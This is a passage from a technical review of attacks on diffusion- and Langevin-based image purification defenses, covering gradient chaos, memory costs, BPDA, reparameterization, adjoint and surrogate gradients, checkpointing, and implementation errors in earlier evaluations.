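Hill and colleagues came close to measuring an exploding gradient. They treated their Langevin sampler as a dynamical system and tested whether it was chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between starting points grow exponentially. The usual measure is the maximal Lyapunov exponent:

λ = lim (1/t) · log( |δX(t)| / |δX(0)| ), as t → ∞

Here δX(0) is an infinitesimal change to the starting image and δX(t) is the resulting change at time t. If λ is positive, the change grows by a factor of roughly e^λ per unit of time. The ratio inside the logarithm is how much the product of Jacobians stretches the initial change, so when λ is positive, gradients passed back through a long chain typically grow too.

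Hill and colleagues multiplied the noise term by a factor η and estimated the exponent λ for a range of η values. The exponent was zero at low noise and became positive above a threshold. The defense runs at η = 1, which was just past the threshold, inside the chaotic regime. Only values close to 1 gave realistic images, because less noise made them garish and more noise made them grainy.

They argue that this protects the purifier even against BPDA, which doesn't differentiate through the chain. The chain magnifies small changes to the perturbation, so each purified image may have little in common with the last, and the attacker has trouble making steady progress.

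A large gradient is a problem for PGD because it stays accurate over only a short distance, not because of its size alone. If a derivative is 13,800 and color values run from 0 to 1, the straight-line prediction must fail before the input has changed by 0.0001. Hill and colleagues' attack moved each value much farther than that at every step, by 2/255, or about 0.008.

Averaging gradients over runs can help, since the average loss may vary smoothly even when each run is erratic. Hill and colleagues averaged over 15 runs, but if the gradients from single runs are typically 1,000 times as large as their average, the attacker needs about a million runs to make the error as small as that average.

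It is unclear how far this applies to their defense, because the Lyapunov exponent describes an endless chain and theirs stops after 1,500 steps. Over that length, an exponent of 0.001 per step would magnify a change about 4.5 times, while 0.01 would magnify it more than three million times. A sampler just past the threshold might have an exponent closer to 0.001.

The exponent also measures differences in pixels rather than labels, and two runs can differ at every pixel and still get the same label. Despite the chaos, BPDA with EOT did far more damage than the attack that ignored the purifier, so the approximate gradients evidently contained useful information.

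### A diffusion chain with an exact answer

Diffusion chains can also amplify a gradient. *ADT* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning image generators, shows this in closed form for DRTune, a training method that leaves out the network's own derivative when it passes gradients back through a chain. With DDIM, a sampler that can run without fresh noise, each step then multiplies the gradient by a ratio. The ratios cancel to leave 1/αₜ, where αₜ is the factor by which noising has scaled the image down. Because αₜ approaches zero for pure noise, *ADT* concludes that the gradient explodes.

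On the usual noise schedule, a chain that starts from nearly pure noise would amplify the gradient about 150 times. DiffPure starts from t* = 0.1, where the scaling factor is 0.95 and the amplification is only 1.06 times. A full gradient also includes the network's derivative, which can reverse this amplification. A simple example shows how, though it isn't a model of real images.

Suppose that clean data are single numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance s². Let a be the share of the signal's variance that remains at t*, which is α(t*) in DiffPure's notation. After noising, the data have variance

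v = a·s² + 1 − a

and the exact score at a noisy value x is −x/v, with a replaced by α(t) at earlier times. The reverse equation is then linear. With the noise held fixed, its derivative does not depend on the input or on the random draws. Solving it from t* back to 0 gives a derivative of √a · s²/v, and the initial noising contributes another factor of √a. The derivative of the purified output with respect to the original input is therefore

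a·s² / (a·s² + 1 − a)

At t* = 0.1, a is about 0.896. For s² = 1, the derivative is 0.896, so almost 90 percent of any small change to the input remains after purification. For s² = 0.0001, the derivative is about 0.0009, so the purifier removes nearly all of the change.

These results do not depend on the number of steps the solver takes, provided the steps are small enough to follow the equation accurately. In the second case, the average factor per step would be about 0.93 with 100 steps and about 0.993 with 1,000. The product is the same, so depth alone does not determine whether a gradient vanishes.

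The example also shows that a small gradient can accurately reflect what the purifier does. Images vary a great deal in some directions, such as overall brightness, and very little in others, such as pixel-sized grain. An ideal purifier for Gaussian data would preserve most changes in the high-variance directions and suppress changes in the low-variance ones. The gradient with respect to grain would be tiny because the purifier removes grain. An attacker should not try to recover that part of the gradient, and could concentrate on the directions the purifier preserves.

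Real images are not Gaussian, and the derivative can then change sharply from one input to another. Suppose that the only clean values are 1 and −1, equally likely, and that a purifier goes from the noisy input to the average clean value in one step. Its output is

tanh( √a · x(t*) / (1 − a) )

When the noise draw is zero, the derivative with respect to the original input is about a millionth at an input of 1 and 8.6 at an input of 0, halfway between the two clean values. A single step can therefore produce both a nearly vanished gradient and an amplified one. The function is truly flat around 1, but an attacker with a large enough perturbation limit could still reach the steep part.

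*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) offers some evidence of flatness in real purifiers. It maps how they respond to local perturbations and finds many smooth regions where the response is stable and goes in one direction, and fewer where it returns to the clean response. This counts against the idea that purifier gradients are mostly chaotic. It is weaker evidence that they are small, because the paper interprets the smooth regions as places where the purifier suppresses or redirects a perturbation, and a redirected perturbation still changes the output.

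### Whether depth weakens attacks on diffusion purifiers

Papers nevertheless often argue that depth makes gradients vanish or explode. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) note that DiffPure runs hundreds of sampling iterations, each through a score network with tens of layers. They count thousands of layers in total, infer that gradients could vanish or explode, and give this as one reason to add a loss at intermediate steps. They report no gradient norms, although backpropagation already produces the gradient at every intermediate image and recording its size would take almost no extra computation.

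Counting layers probably exaggerates the problem. Each diffusion step rescales the old image and adds a correction from the score network, so a gradient can pass back through the rescaling without going through the network's layers. Those layers affect the correction, which shrinks as the steps get shorter.

The number of steps can also be a poor guide to whether gradients vanish in purifiers that use the input repeatedly. Defense-GAN starts from random vectors that don't depend on the image, but each of its 200 search steps compares the generator's output with the image. Its gradient is therefore a sum of contributions from all the steps. The first step's contribution may vanish as it passes through the other 199, but the last step's contribution doesn't pass through any other step.

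Kang and colleagues report that robust accuracy depends on the length of the diffusion. In their ImageNet tests with a ResNet-50 classifier, it rose from 12.46 percent at a length of 50 to 28.13 percent at 150, then fell to 26.83 percent at 200. They suggest that short diffusions are easier to attack because their gradients are easier to compute. But a longer diffusion in these tests also adds more noise, which should remove more of the perturbation, so we cannot separate the two effects from these results.

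*ADBM* (2024) provides a better comparison because it varies the number of denoising steps and attacks with full gradients. With the DDIM sampler, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 41.21 percent with 100 steps, 41.02 percent with 10 and 41.41 percent with one. If more steps had hidden the gradient from the attack, robust accuracy should have been higher with 100 steps than with one.

With DDPM, a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, robust accuracy fell from 45.83 percent at 100 steps to 31.25 percent at five. But clean accuracy also fell, from 90.49 to 68.75 percent. The shorter chain produced worse images, so the drop in robust accuracy is not evidence that its gradients were better.

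Gradient problems can also appear in very short chains. Two earlier energy-based defenses used about ten Langevin steps, and their designers tested them with attacks that backpropagated through the whole chain. Hill and colleagues found that PGD on the classifier alone was as strong as those attacks or much stronger, leaving one defense with 36.74 percent accuracy and the other with 12.55 percent. Attacks that account for the purifier should not be weaker than attacks that ignore it. Hill and colleagues suspect that second derivatives weakened the full-chain attacks. These derivatives appear in backpropagation because each Langevin update already contains a gradient.

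Gradients can also explode without a long chain of steps. Athalye and colleagues found this in a defense that randomly switches off parts of the classifier, where the backward pass divided by numbers very close to zero.

Kassis and colleagues attribute the poor results of early attacks on diffusion purifiers to inaccurate gradient computation and flawed testing, while Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, blame the averaging of gradients over random runs. Neither explanation requires the true gradient to vanish. Without published gradient norms for these purifiers, vanishing remains a possible cause, but the DDIM results make it hard to treat depth as the main cause.

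### Memory that grows with every step

The memory problem is much better documented. To multiply a gradient by a step's Jacobian, backpropagation needs the intermediate values the network computed during that step, and ordinary software stores these values for every step until the backward pass reaches it. Nie and colleagues therefore give the memory requirement as O(N), meaning that it grows in proportion to the number of network evaluations.

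Kang and colleagues measured this growth with batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, on a graphics card with 49,140 MB of memory:

| Diffusion length | Memory for ordinary backpropagation |
|---|---|
| 5 | 14,491 MB |
| 10 | 23,735 MB |
| 15 | 32,905 MB |
| 20 | 38,771 MB |
| 30 | no result |

Between lengths of 5 and 20, each additional step took about 1,600 MB on average. At that rate, a length of 30 would need about 55,000 MB, more than the card had, and a length of 100 would need roughly 170,000 MB.

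Memory use also depends on how many images the attacker processes together. The estimate for 100 steps works out to about 11,000 MB for each of the 16 images, so a single image would fit on the same card. For small images, memory often runs out only when the attacker processes a whole batch at once. Processing one image at a time avoids this limit but makes an already slow attack slower, since each image may need thousands of passes through the purifier. The limit is much harder to avoid with ImageNet purifiers, which commonly handle images of 256 by 256 pixels, with 64 times as many color values as the small images.

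The resources that backpropagation requires have influenced which purifiers researchers test and how they attack them. Nie and colleagues observe that earlier purification papers used either black-box attacks or approximate gradients. Kang and colleagues describe one study that backpropagated through a diffusion purifier, but only at short lengths such as 14 on CIFAR-10. In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), Yang, Cao and colleagues wanted perturbations that would survive purification and then disrupt the fine-tuning of an image generator. They judged direct backpropagation through both stages too inefficient and attacked the purifier separately.

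Methods that save memory by recomputing intermediate values have since removed much of this obstacle, but they don't reduce the number of network evaluations. *NADD* (2026) still describes full gradients as demanding for chains of several hundred steps. Its own purifier uses a 38-step chain, which makes full gradients possible. Where full gradients are not possible, the paper uses an approximation.

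## Attacks that replace the purifier's gradient with an approximation

An attacker who cannot compute a purifier's gradient can often succeed without it. Athalye and colleagues introduced two ways to do this in 2018. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real purifier to compute the output but uses a simpler function to compute the gradient. Reparameterization restricts the search to images that the purifier would return unchanged. BPDA became the standard test for purifiers, including diffusion purifiers, which probably violate its central assumption.

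### How BPDA works

In the simplest form of BPDA, each step of the attack goes as follows:

1. Run the real purifier on the current image x to get z = g(x).
2. Run the classifier on z and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to z, written u = ∇L(f(z), y).
3. Treat u as if it were the gradient with respect to x, and take an ordinary PGD step from x.

By the chain rule, the exact gradient of the loss with respect to the input x is Jᵀu, where J is the Jacobian of the purifier g and u is the gradient of the loss with respect to the purified image g(x). A purifier should return nearly the image it received, so g(x) ≈ x, and Athalye and colleagues infer that its derivative is close to that of the identity function. Replacing J with the identity matrix gives u as the approximate gradient. The attacker never differentiates the purifier, so memory use does not grow with the length of the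 purification chain.

This derivation has a gap, because two functions can be close in value and have very different derivatives. Rounding every color value to the nearest multiple of 16 moves it by at most 8 levels, but the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere. BPDA still works against rounding because PGD takes steps of a finite size, and over several steps the rounded value does rise with the original. For a step v, the loss rises by roughly

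u · ( g(x + v) − g(x) )

and BPDA assumes that the bracket is close to v. The purified image therefore has to move with the input, and this matters more than whether it resembles the input. If a purifier added the same tint to every image, its output would look wrong, but BPDA would give the exact gradient. If it shrank every change to a tenth, PGD would lose nothing, since it uses only the gradient's signs.

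The backward pass can use a function other than the identity. Thermometer encoding, another 2018 defense, turned each color value into a row of ones and zeros recording which thresholds the value exceeded. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jump from zero to one at each threshold with a ramp on the backward pass. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 0.031 (about 8/255), BPDA reduced accuracy to 0 percent, compared with 50 percent under the designers' own attack.

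### The attack on PixelDefend

PixelDefend suits BPDA well because its output always stays within 16 color levels of the input on CIFAR-10 and often shifts with the input. If the probability of a color value is still rising at the edge of that range, PixelDefend picks the value at the edge, so raising the original value by one level usually raises the output by one level. If the probability peaks inside the range, a small change to the original value has no direct effect on the output.

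Athalye and colleagues attacked a version of PixelDefend built on PixelCNN++, a later model of the same kind, because a trained copy was available. Without the defense, their normally trained classifier had 95 percent accuracy on clean images. With the defense, its accuracy under BPDA was 9 percent at a perturbation limit of 0.031. Song and colleagues had reported 46 percent at nearly the same limit, but with a different classifier and attacks that did not account for the purifier.

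The attack was also fast. At PixelDefend's reported speed, 100 BPDA steps would take about 28 seconds of purification per image, compared with six minutes for Song and colleagues' failed attack through the whole purifier.

Athalye and colleagues also combined PixelDefend with the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and found that the combination was no more robust than the classifier alone, which had 47 percent accuracy under attack. Song and colleagues had reported 70 percent for PixelDefend combined with a different classifier, trained only against one-step attacks. That classifier alone had zero accuracy under the strongest attack at 8/255, so the combination's apparent robustness depended on PixelDefend.

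### Why the real purifier stays in the forward pass

Using the approximation on both the forward and backward passes would be simpler, but with the identity function it would remove the purifier from the calculation and reduce the attack to ordinary PGD on the classifier alone. Athalye and colleagues report that replacing the defense on both passes was completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding.

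An attacker who leaves the purifier out of the forward pass ends up computing gradients at the wrong images. PGD often fools an undefended classifier within a few steps. After that, the attack keeps raising the loss at an image the classifier already gets wrong, while the purified version may still get the right label. With the real purifier on the forward pass, the attacker computes each gradient at the image the classifier will actually receive. If the purifier has canceled the last change, the loss at that image has not risen, and the attacker uses the next step to try again to raise it.

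In Hill and colleagues' tests of their Langevin purifier, BPDA with EOT lowered accuracy 24 points further than PGD computed on the classifier alone. Both attacks in effect treated the purifier as the identity on the backward pass, so the difference came mainly from running the real purifier on the forward pass.

Because BPDA keeps the real purifier in the forward pass, the defended system misclassifies any adversarial example that BPDA finds for a deterministic purifier. Robust accuracy under BPDA is therefore a valid upper estimate, but it may be far too high if a poor approximation causes the attack to miss adversarial examples.

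### Reparameterization

Reparameterization avoids both the purifier's gradient and the need to approximate it. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is a differentiable function chosen so that

g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

The purifier then has no effect on any image the attacker considers, and f(g(h(z))) is simply f(h(z)). To attack an original image x₀, the attacker searches for a z that makes

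‖h(z) − x₀‖² − c · L(f(h(z)), y)

as small as possible. The first term keeps the new image close to the original, the second rewards a wrong label, and c sets the balance between them. The gradient passes through h once, however many steps the purifier runs, so it has no long chain in which to vanish or explode.

This limits the attacker to images that h can produce, and there may be no adversarial example among them within the perturbation limit. The purifier must also leave those images unchanged. For a purifier meant to return the generator output closest to its input, the generator is the natural choice of h. Athalye and colleagues tried this on Defense-GAN, but Defense-GAN's imperfect search changed the images, so they needed BPDA there too.

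DiffPure cannot meet the condition exactly, because it adds fresh noise to every input and so returns a slightly different image each time. An attacker could look for images whose wrong label survives purification, but checking for that means including the purifier in the calculation again. Researchers who found the gradient of a diffusion purifier impractical to compute therefore mostly used BPDA.

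### Testing the assumption

*On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond* (Chen, Xie and Zhu, 2020) tested how much BPDA depends on the purified image resembling the input. The paper used Defense-GAN on two MNIST digits and reduced the generator's input from 32 numbers to 8, which made the defense less able to reproduce its input images. The average perturbation that BPDA needed rose from 7.13 to 11.60. The average for an attack that differentiated through a few steps of the purifier's search rose only from 5.57 to 5.76. Adversarial examples therefore still existed almost as close to the original images, but BPDA had become much worse at finding them.

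Diffusion purifiers make the assumption harder to defend because they alter even clean images and do so at random. Attackers deal with the randomness by combining BPDA with EOT. They purify the image n times to get z₁ to zₙ and average the classifier's gradients:

(1/n) · Σᵢ ∇L( f(zᵢ), y )

where each gradient is taken with respect to zᵢ. The exact calculation would multiply each of these gradients by the Jacobian of its own purification run before averaging. Averaging over more runs reduces the random error but does not bring back the missing Jacobians, so the estimate settles on the wrong direction.

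The error in BPDA's gradient depends on how unevenly the purifier treats different changes. Suppose a purifier keeps 90 percent of a broad change in brightness but only 0.1 percent of a fine-grained pattern, much like the ideal purifier for Gaussian data, and the classifier's gradient is 1 for the broad change and 10 for the fine one. The exact gradient through the whole system is 0.9 for the broad change and 0.01 for the fine one, but BPDA still uses 1 and 10. Nearly all of its step therefore goes toward a pattern that the purifier will erase, and the loss rises only about a ninth as much as it would with an exact-gradient step of the same length. The attack still makes progress, but it may reach the perturbation limit before it changes the label.

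An experiment by Lee and Kim suggests that resemblance between a purifier's input and output is not enough to make BPDA effective. They tested GDMP, the guided purifier of Wang and colleagues, with and without the guidance that pulls the purified image back towards the input. With the stronger of two kinds of guidance, clean accuracy rose from 87.70 to 93.75 percent, which suggests that the outputs resembled the inputs more closely. BPDA should have become stronger if resemblance were enough, but robust accuracy under it barely changed, from 75.23 to 74.02 percent. An attack that used gradients through a shortened purification chain became far more effective, so guidance had weakened the defense.

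### The 2026 response maps

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, from July 2026, offers an explanation of why BPDA does badly against diffusion purifiers. It maps the changes that several purifiers make to the same clean image. Blurring filters and JPEG compression left the image close to the original, while diffusion purifiers made stronger, structured changes. The paper concludes that diffusion purifiers are too far from the identity function for BPDA's gradient to fit them. But the comparison is visual and includes no gradients, so it shows only how closely each purifier's output resembles the clean input.

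A second set of maps in the same paper bears more directly on whether the output moves with the input, although the paper uses them mainly to compare purifiers with one another. To make a map, the researchers purified an image ten times and averaged the results to get a baseline. They then raised or lowered each color value at random by 16/255, purified the altered image ten times, averaged again and subtracted the baseline. They did this for five random patterns and sorted the color values into three groups:

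- Purified: none of the five responses exceeds 2/255.
- Smooth: all five responses exceed 2/255 and have the same sign, although the input rose in some patterns and fell in others.
- Sensitive: everything else.

BPDA assumes that the purifier behaves like the identity, in which case each color value would change by the full 16/255, in the same direction as the input. A purified value changes by at most an eighth of that, and a smooth value moves in the wrong direction for at least one pattern, so both contradict the assumption. The paper reports that stronger purifiers have more values in these two groups, and that smooth values are more common than purified ones.

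Some of the smooth values may be an artifact of the method, because all five responses share one baseline. If a purifier's output varied widely between runs but did not depend on the pattern, the baseline would still be the highest or lowest of the six averages for a third of the color values, and nearly all of those would count as smooth.

Random patterns may also exaggerate BPDA's difficulties. A 5-by-5 averaging filter shrinks random noise to about a fifth of its size, but BPDA works well against such filters. Adversarial perturbations can contain broader patterns, which blurring weakens less. The maps make the paper's explanation plausible, but they do not measure how far BPDA's direction is from the right one.

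The paper also tested BPDA with EOT as an attack, at a limit of 4/255. It created adversarial images against a three-step DDIM purifier and then tried the same images on other purifiers:

| Purifier | Type | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | noise and blur | 81.8% |
| Mean | blur | 77.6% |
| SSNI, by Sun and colleagues | diffusion | 64.0% |
| JPEG | compression | 54.2% |
| MimicDiffusion | diffusion | 48.6% |
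| DCDefense | diffusion | 22.6% |
| DiffPure | diffusion | 15.8% |
| ContrastDiff | diffusion | 15.8% |

BPDA did worse against most of the diffusion purifiers than against the simple filters, but it did better against SSNI than against JPEG. The paper's description of BPDA as ineffective against diffusion purifiers is therefore too broad. The attack never used the target purifier, so these rates also depend on how closely each purifier resembles the DDIM one.

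The result for DiffPure is easier to interpret because the paper's own attack used the same DDIM purifier and perturbation limit, but computed the purifier's real gradient instead of approximating it with the identity. That attack succeeded against DiffPure on 63.6 percent of images, so BPDA missed many adversarial examples.

### Defenses that relied on BPDA

BPDA earned its reputation against simpler defenses. Athalye and colleagues used it, with EOT where needed, to break JPEG compression and several other image transformations on ImageNet. In 2020 Hill and colleagues called BPDA with EOT the strongest known attack on defenses that preprocess the input, citing an image-reconstruction defense whose accuracy it had cut to 15 percent. These successes did not show that BPDA would find most of the adversarial examples for a purifier with 1,500 Langevin updates, but Hill and colleagues still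 relied on BPDA with EOT for their 54.9 percent figure.

Lee and Kim found the same reliance in GDMP and two other defenses from 2021 and 2022, ADP, which runs Langevin updates with a score network, and DISCO, which predicts clean colors from local parts of the image. The designers of all three had treated BPDA as the strongest white-box attack, partly because it did not require the purifier's gradients. All three were much less robust when Lee and Kim attacked them with gradients computed through the defense. *NADD* calls it unrealistic for a white-box attack to leave out the diffusion model's gradients, as GDMP's evaluation did.

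A failed BPDA attack on a diffusion purifier is weak evidence of robustness. The attack may fail because there are no adversarial examples within the perturbation limit, or because the classifier's gradient points towards changes that the purifier removes. An evaluator can check for the second cause without differentiating the purifier. They take one BPDA step, rerun the purifier with the same random draws, and compare the actual rise in the loss with the predicted rise, which is the step size times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. If the loss rises far less than predicted, or falls, BPDA's identity approximation is poor for that purifier.

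Running the attack for more steps is a less reliable remedy. *PurSAMERE* (2026), which presents a purifier that is hard to differentiate, acknowledges that the identity gives only an approximate gradient and uses up to 200 steps to strengthen the attack. Extra steps help if the gradient errors differ from step to step and partly cancel, but they help much less if the purifier keeps removing the same kind of change.

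Saving computation is still a common reason for choosing BPDA. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses it for its adaptive attack because differentiating through the diffusion process takes too much computation. The attack runs for 20 steps, with 8 purifications per step, on 240 recordings. *TARO* (2026), another diffusion purification paper, reports results under PGD with EOT as well as BPDA.

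## Computing the gradient through a whole diffusion purifier

BPDA leaves out how the purifier responds to its input. An attacker who wants this information has to differentiate the purification chain, which for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 has 100 steps. Ordinary backpropagation through so many steps rarely fits in memory for a batch of images, so researchers have used three methods that need less memory. The adjoint method retraces the chain from the purified image instead of storing it, the surrogate process differentiates a shorter chain, and checkpointing stores the image between steps and recomputes everything else. Only checkpointing gives the exact gradient of the chain that the defender runs, and only if the code has no mistakes. Kassis and colleagues found mistakes in every earlier implementation they examined.

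### The adjoint method

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method to test DiffPure. Let F stand for the part of DiffPure's reverse equation that multiplies dt:

F(x, t) = −½ β(t) [ x + 2 s(x, t) ]

Let z(t) be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image at time t. The attacker has the purified image x(0), and can compute z(0) by differentiating the classifier alone. They then solve two equations together, from 0 back up to t*:

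dx = F(x, t) dt + √β(t) dw̄

dz = −(∂F/∂x)ᵀ z dt

The equation for x retraces the purifier's path, using the same noise draws in reverse order to remove the noise the purifier added. The equation for z carries the gradient along that path and has no noise term because the noise does not depend on the image. At t*, z is the gradient with respect to the noisy image, and multiplying it by √α(t*) gives the gradient with respect to the original input.

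(Nie and colleagues print the equation for z without the minus sign. This looks like a slip: for Gaussian data with a variance of 1, it would give a derivative of 1/√α(t*), while the exact formula in their appendix gives √α(t*). Their experiments used a library routine, so the slip need not have affected the results.)

The solver stores at most one image, one gradient and the intermediate values of one network evaluation at a time, so its memory use stays constant however many steps the purifier runs.

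### Why the retraced path drifts

The method is exact for a continuous equation, but a real purifier takes a finite number of steps. A step of size h turns the image xₖ into

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − h F(xₖ, tₖ) + nₖ

where nₖ is the noise for that step. Undoing it exactly would require F(xₖ, tₖ), but the attacker's solver does not have xₖ, which is what it is trying to recover. It evaluates F at the image it does have:

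x̃ₖ = xₖ₊₁ + h F(xₖ₊₁, tₖ₊₁) − nₖ

The recovered image x̃ₖ differs from the true one by h times the difference between the two values of F. The solver then starts its next step from the wrong image, so the errors build up.

These errors can also grow, because a purifier shrinks differences between images and retracing its path enlarges them. In the earlier example of Gaussian data with a variance of 0.0001, denoising shrinks the difference between two noisy inputs by a factor of about 1,100. An error made at the clean end of the path would therefore be about 1,100 times as large when the solver reached t*.

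The gradient inherits these errors. The exact rule for the discrete chain, with uₖ as the gradient with respect to xₖ, is

uₖ = ( I − h ∂F/∂x )ᵀ uₖ₊₁, with the derivative taken at xₖ and tₖ

The adjoint solver applies the same rule but takes the derivative at the recovered image and at the neighboring time. If the score network's derivative changes quickly from one image to the next, the two gradients can point in different directions. Both errors vanish as h approaches zero, but the defender's chain has a fixed h.

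Nie and colleagues tested the method on one-dimensional Gaussian data, for which they knew the correct gradient, and found that the error shrank steadily as the step size decreased. But the score of a Gaussian is linear, so its derivative is the same at every x. A badly retraced path would not have changed the gradient, so the test could not have detected one.

Lee and Kim made a more direct comparison on images. They used a deterministic version of the purifier with only ten steps, few enough for ordinary backpropagation. Under the same attack, robust accuracy was 70 percent with adjoint gradients and 36 percent with exact gradients.

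Solver error may not fully explain the adjoint method's poor results on DiffPure itself. DiffPure's steps are a tenth as large as those in the ten-step comparison, and Nie and colleagues report, without giving figures, that reducing them by another factor of ten hardly changed robust accuracy. If solver error had been weakening the attack, the smaller steps should have strengthened it, unless they were still too large.

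The adjoint method also requires the purifier to be defined by a differential equation. Kang and colleagues point out that it does not apply to purifiers defined as a sequence of discrete steps, such as those built on DDPM.

### The surrogate process

Lee and Kim proposed differentiating a shorter chain that removes the same total amount of noise. This is possible because a diffusion model can skip noise levels. At each step, the network estimates the noise ε̂ in the current image x, which gives an estimate of the finished image:

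x̂₀ = ( x − √(1 − α) · ε̂ ) / √α

The sampler then puts back the amount of noise that belongs to the next, lower level, where α has the value α′:

x′ = √α′ · x̂₀ + √(1 − α′ − σ²) · ε̂ + σ · n

Here n is fresh noise and σ sets how much is added, with σ = 0 giving DDIM. A step can skip noise levels, so the same network can go from t* to 0 in 100 steps or in five.

For DiffPure, Lee and Kim used 20 steps instead of 100. For GDMP, they cut each of the four rounds from 36 denoising steps to six. GPU memory was the limit, since at most 20 steps fit in 40 GB on CIFAR-10 and at most ten on ImageNet.

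The attacker uses a shortened diffusion chain for both the forward and the backward pass, then tests the finished adversarial image on the full purifier. The gradient is exact for the short chain, but the full purifier is a different function. Unlike the identity function in BPDA, the short chain still purifies, so the attacker can use it on the forward pass too and compute gradients at images much like those the classifier will receive.

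Fewer, larger steps make the approximation worse. Against DiffPure, robust accuracy was 47 percent with 20 surrogate steps, 50 percent with ten and 63 percent with four. But when Lee and Kim doubled the noise the purifier adds, adding surrogate steps sometimes weakened the attack. A longer chain draws more noise, which may make its gradients harder to average.

An attacker therefore has to try several surrogates, and the best one may be very different from the purifier. Lee and Kim's own defense purifies each image eight times, with 470 denoising steps in total. Of the six surrogates they tried against it, the most effective had three rounds and seven steps in total. It did only slightly better than one with four rounds and 20 steps, so this result does not show that short surrogates are better. The defense's reported robustness still depends on gradients from a chain with about 1.5 percent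 as many steps as the defense, and an attack with exact gradients could well lower it.

This saves considerable time. Lee and Kim estimated that testing even a chain of 30 network evaluations with their usual attack would take almost ten days on one graphics card. Memory use still grows with the length of the surrogate, because the surrogate uses ordinary backpropagation.

### Checkpointing

The images passed between steps need very little memory compared with the values inside the score network: 100 CIFAR-10 images in single precision take about 1.2 MB. Checkpointing keeps these images, throws away everything else and recomputes it when needed. Programmers had long used the technique to train deep networks, and Kang and colleagues applied it to diffusion purifiers in 2023. Their segment-wise algorithm works as follows:

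1. Run the purifier normally, without recording the values needed for differentiation. Store the image after every step.
2. Run the classifier on the purified image and compute u, the gradient of the loss with respect to that image.
3. Take the stored input of the last step and run that one step again, this time recording the intermediate values.
4. Backpropagate u through the step. The result is the gradient with respect to the step's input, and it becomes the new u.
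5. Delete the recorded values, move to the step before, and repeat until u reaches the original image.

For step 4, the program does not have to write out the Jacobian, which would have more than nine million entries for a CIFAR-10 image. It computes

uₖ = ∇ ⟨ Gₖ(xₖ), uₖ₊₁ ⟩

where Gₖ(xₖ) is the output of step k and ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two images entry by entry and adds up the results. The gradient is taken with respect to xₖ, with uₖ₊₁ held constant. It equals the transposed Jacobian of the step times uₖ₊₁, which is what the chain rule requires. The algorithm makes no approximation anywhere, so for plain DiffPure the answer is the one ordinary backpropagation would give with enough memory.

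Kang and colleagues measured the cost for batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images:

| Diffusion length | Time, ordinary backpropagation | Time, segment-wise | Memory, segment-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 s | 0.44 s | 2,773 MB |
| 10 | 0.83 s | 0.85 s | 2,731 MB |
| 20 | 1.80 s | 1.82 s | 2,819 MB |
| 30 | out of memory | 2.67 s | 2,884 MB |
| 1,000 | out of memory | 85.81 s | 3,941 MB |

Between lengths of 5 and 1,000, memory rose by about 1.2 MB per step, compared with about 1,600 MB per step for ordinary backpropagation.

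This requires one more forward run through the chain. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, a common rule of thumb, the total computation rises by a third. The measured times barely differ. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the backward pass requiring much more computation than the forward pass, but the gap is still smaller than the operation count would suggest.

Checkpointing leaves little reason to use the adjoint method. Both methods run the chain once to purify the image, then evaluate and differentiate the network once more for every step. The adjoint method saves only the memory needed to store the intermediate images, and its gradient is approximate as a result.

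It is less clear which method produced Kang and colleagues' results on DiffPure. Throughout their paper, they describe the segment-wise algorithm as part of the attack, but Kassis and colleagues state in an appendix that the attack on DiffPure still used the adjoint method.

### Coding errors that affect plain DiffPure

Checkpointing is exact only if each recomputed step is the same function as the original. Kassis and colleagues found several ways in which earlier attack code violated this condition or failed elsewhere in the attack, and wrote a module called DiffGrad to correct them. They measured most of the effects by computing a gradient with and without each correction. They mainly report relative error, which is the length of the difference between the two gradients divided by the length of the correct one. Each measurement used a single CIFAR-10 image, so the sizes of these effects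 may not be typical.

A mismatch in the time steps had the largest effect for DiffPure. The score network takes both the image and the time t as inputs. Torchsde, a widely used library for solving stochastic differential equations, converts the starting time to PyTorch's number format and counts down from there. Checkpointing code that counts down with ordinary Python numbers rounds differently, so it reruns each step at a slightly different time. The relative error in the gradient passed 90 percent at t* = 0.03 and reached 100 percent at DiffPure's usual setting of 0.1.

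Kassis and colleagues conclude that the uncorrected gradient was nearly perpendicular to the correct one, but relative error cannot show this. A gradient with the right direction but a hundredth of the right length has a relative error of 99 percent, and PGD would work just as well with it. A perpendicular gradient of the right length would have an error of 141 percent. The share of entries with the wrong sign would have been a better measure of the damage to an attack.

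The size of the effect is also hard to explain by rounding alone. In another test on DiffPure, Kassis and colleagues found that a software library sometimes used a different convolution method when it reran a step, but the resulting rounding difference changed the gradient by only 0.007 percent. They attribute the much larger effect of the time mismatch to errors accumulating over many steps, but checkpointing restarts every step from a stored image, which should limit accumulation. Perhaps the rounding caused the code to skip or repeat a whole step. They say only that earlier attacks "likely" used torchsde, so it is uncertain which published results this error affected.

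The second problem in attacks on plain DiffPure was that they used too few random draws per gradient, a weakness in the attack's settings rather than in checkpointing. Earlier attacks averaged 10 to 20 draws because standard attack software ran them one after another. Kassis and colleagues tested several numbers of draws, computing the averaged gradient 20 times for each and measuring the spread of the results. The spread fell steeply up to about 64 draws and then leveled off.

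DiffGrad purifies many copies of an image at once. Computing a gradient took about 17 seconds for either one copy or ten, and about 53 seconds for 128, which would have taken 36 minutes one at a time. In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, Kassis and colleagues used only ten copies and still got much lower robust accuracy than earlier work, so noise in the averaged gradient was probably not the main reason earlier attacks had failed.

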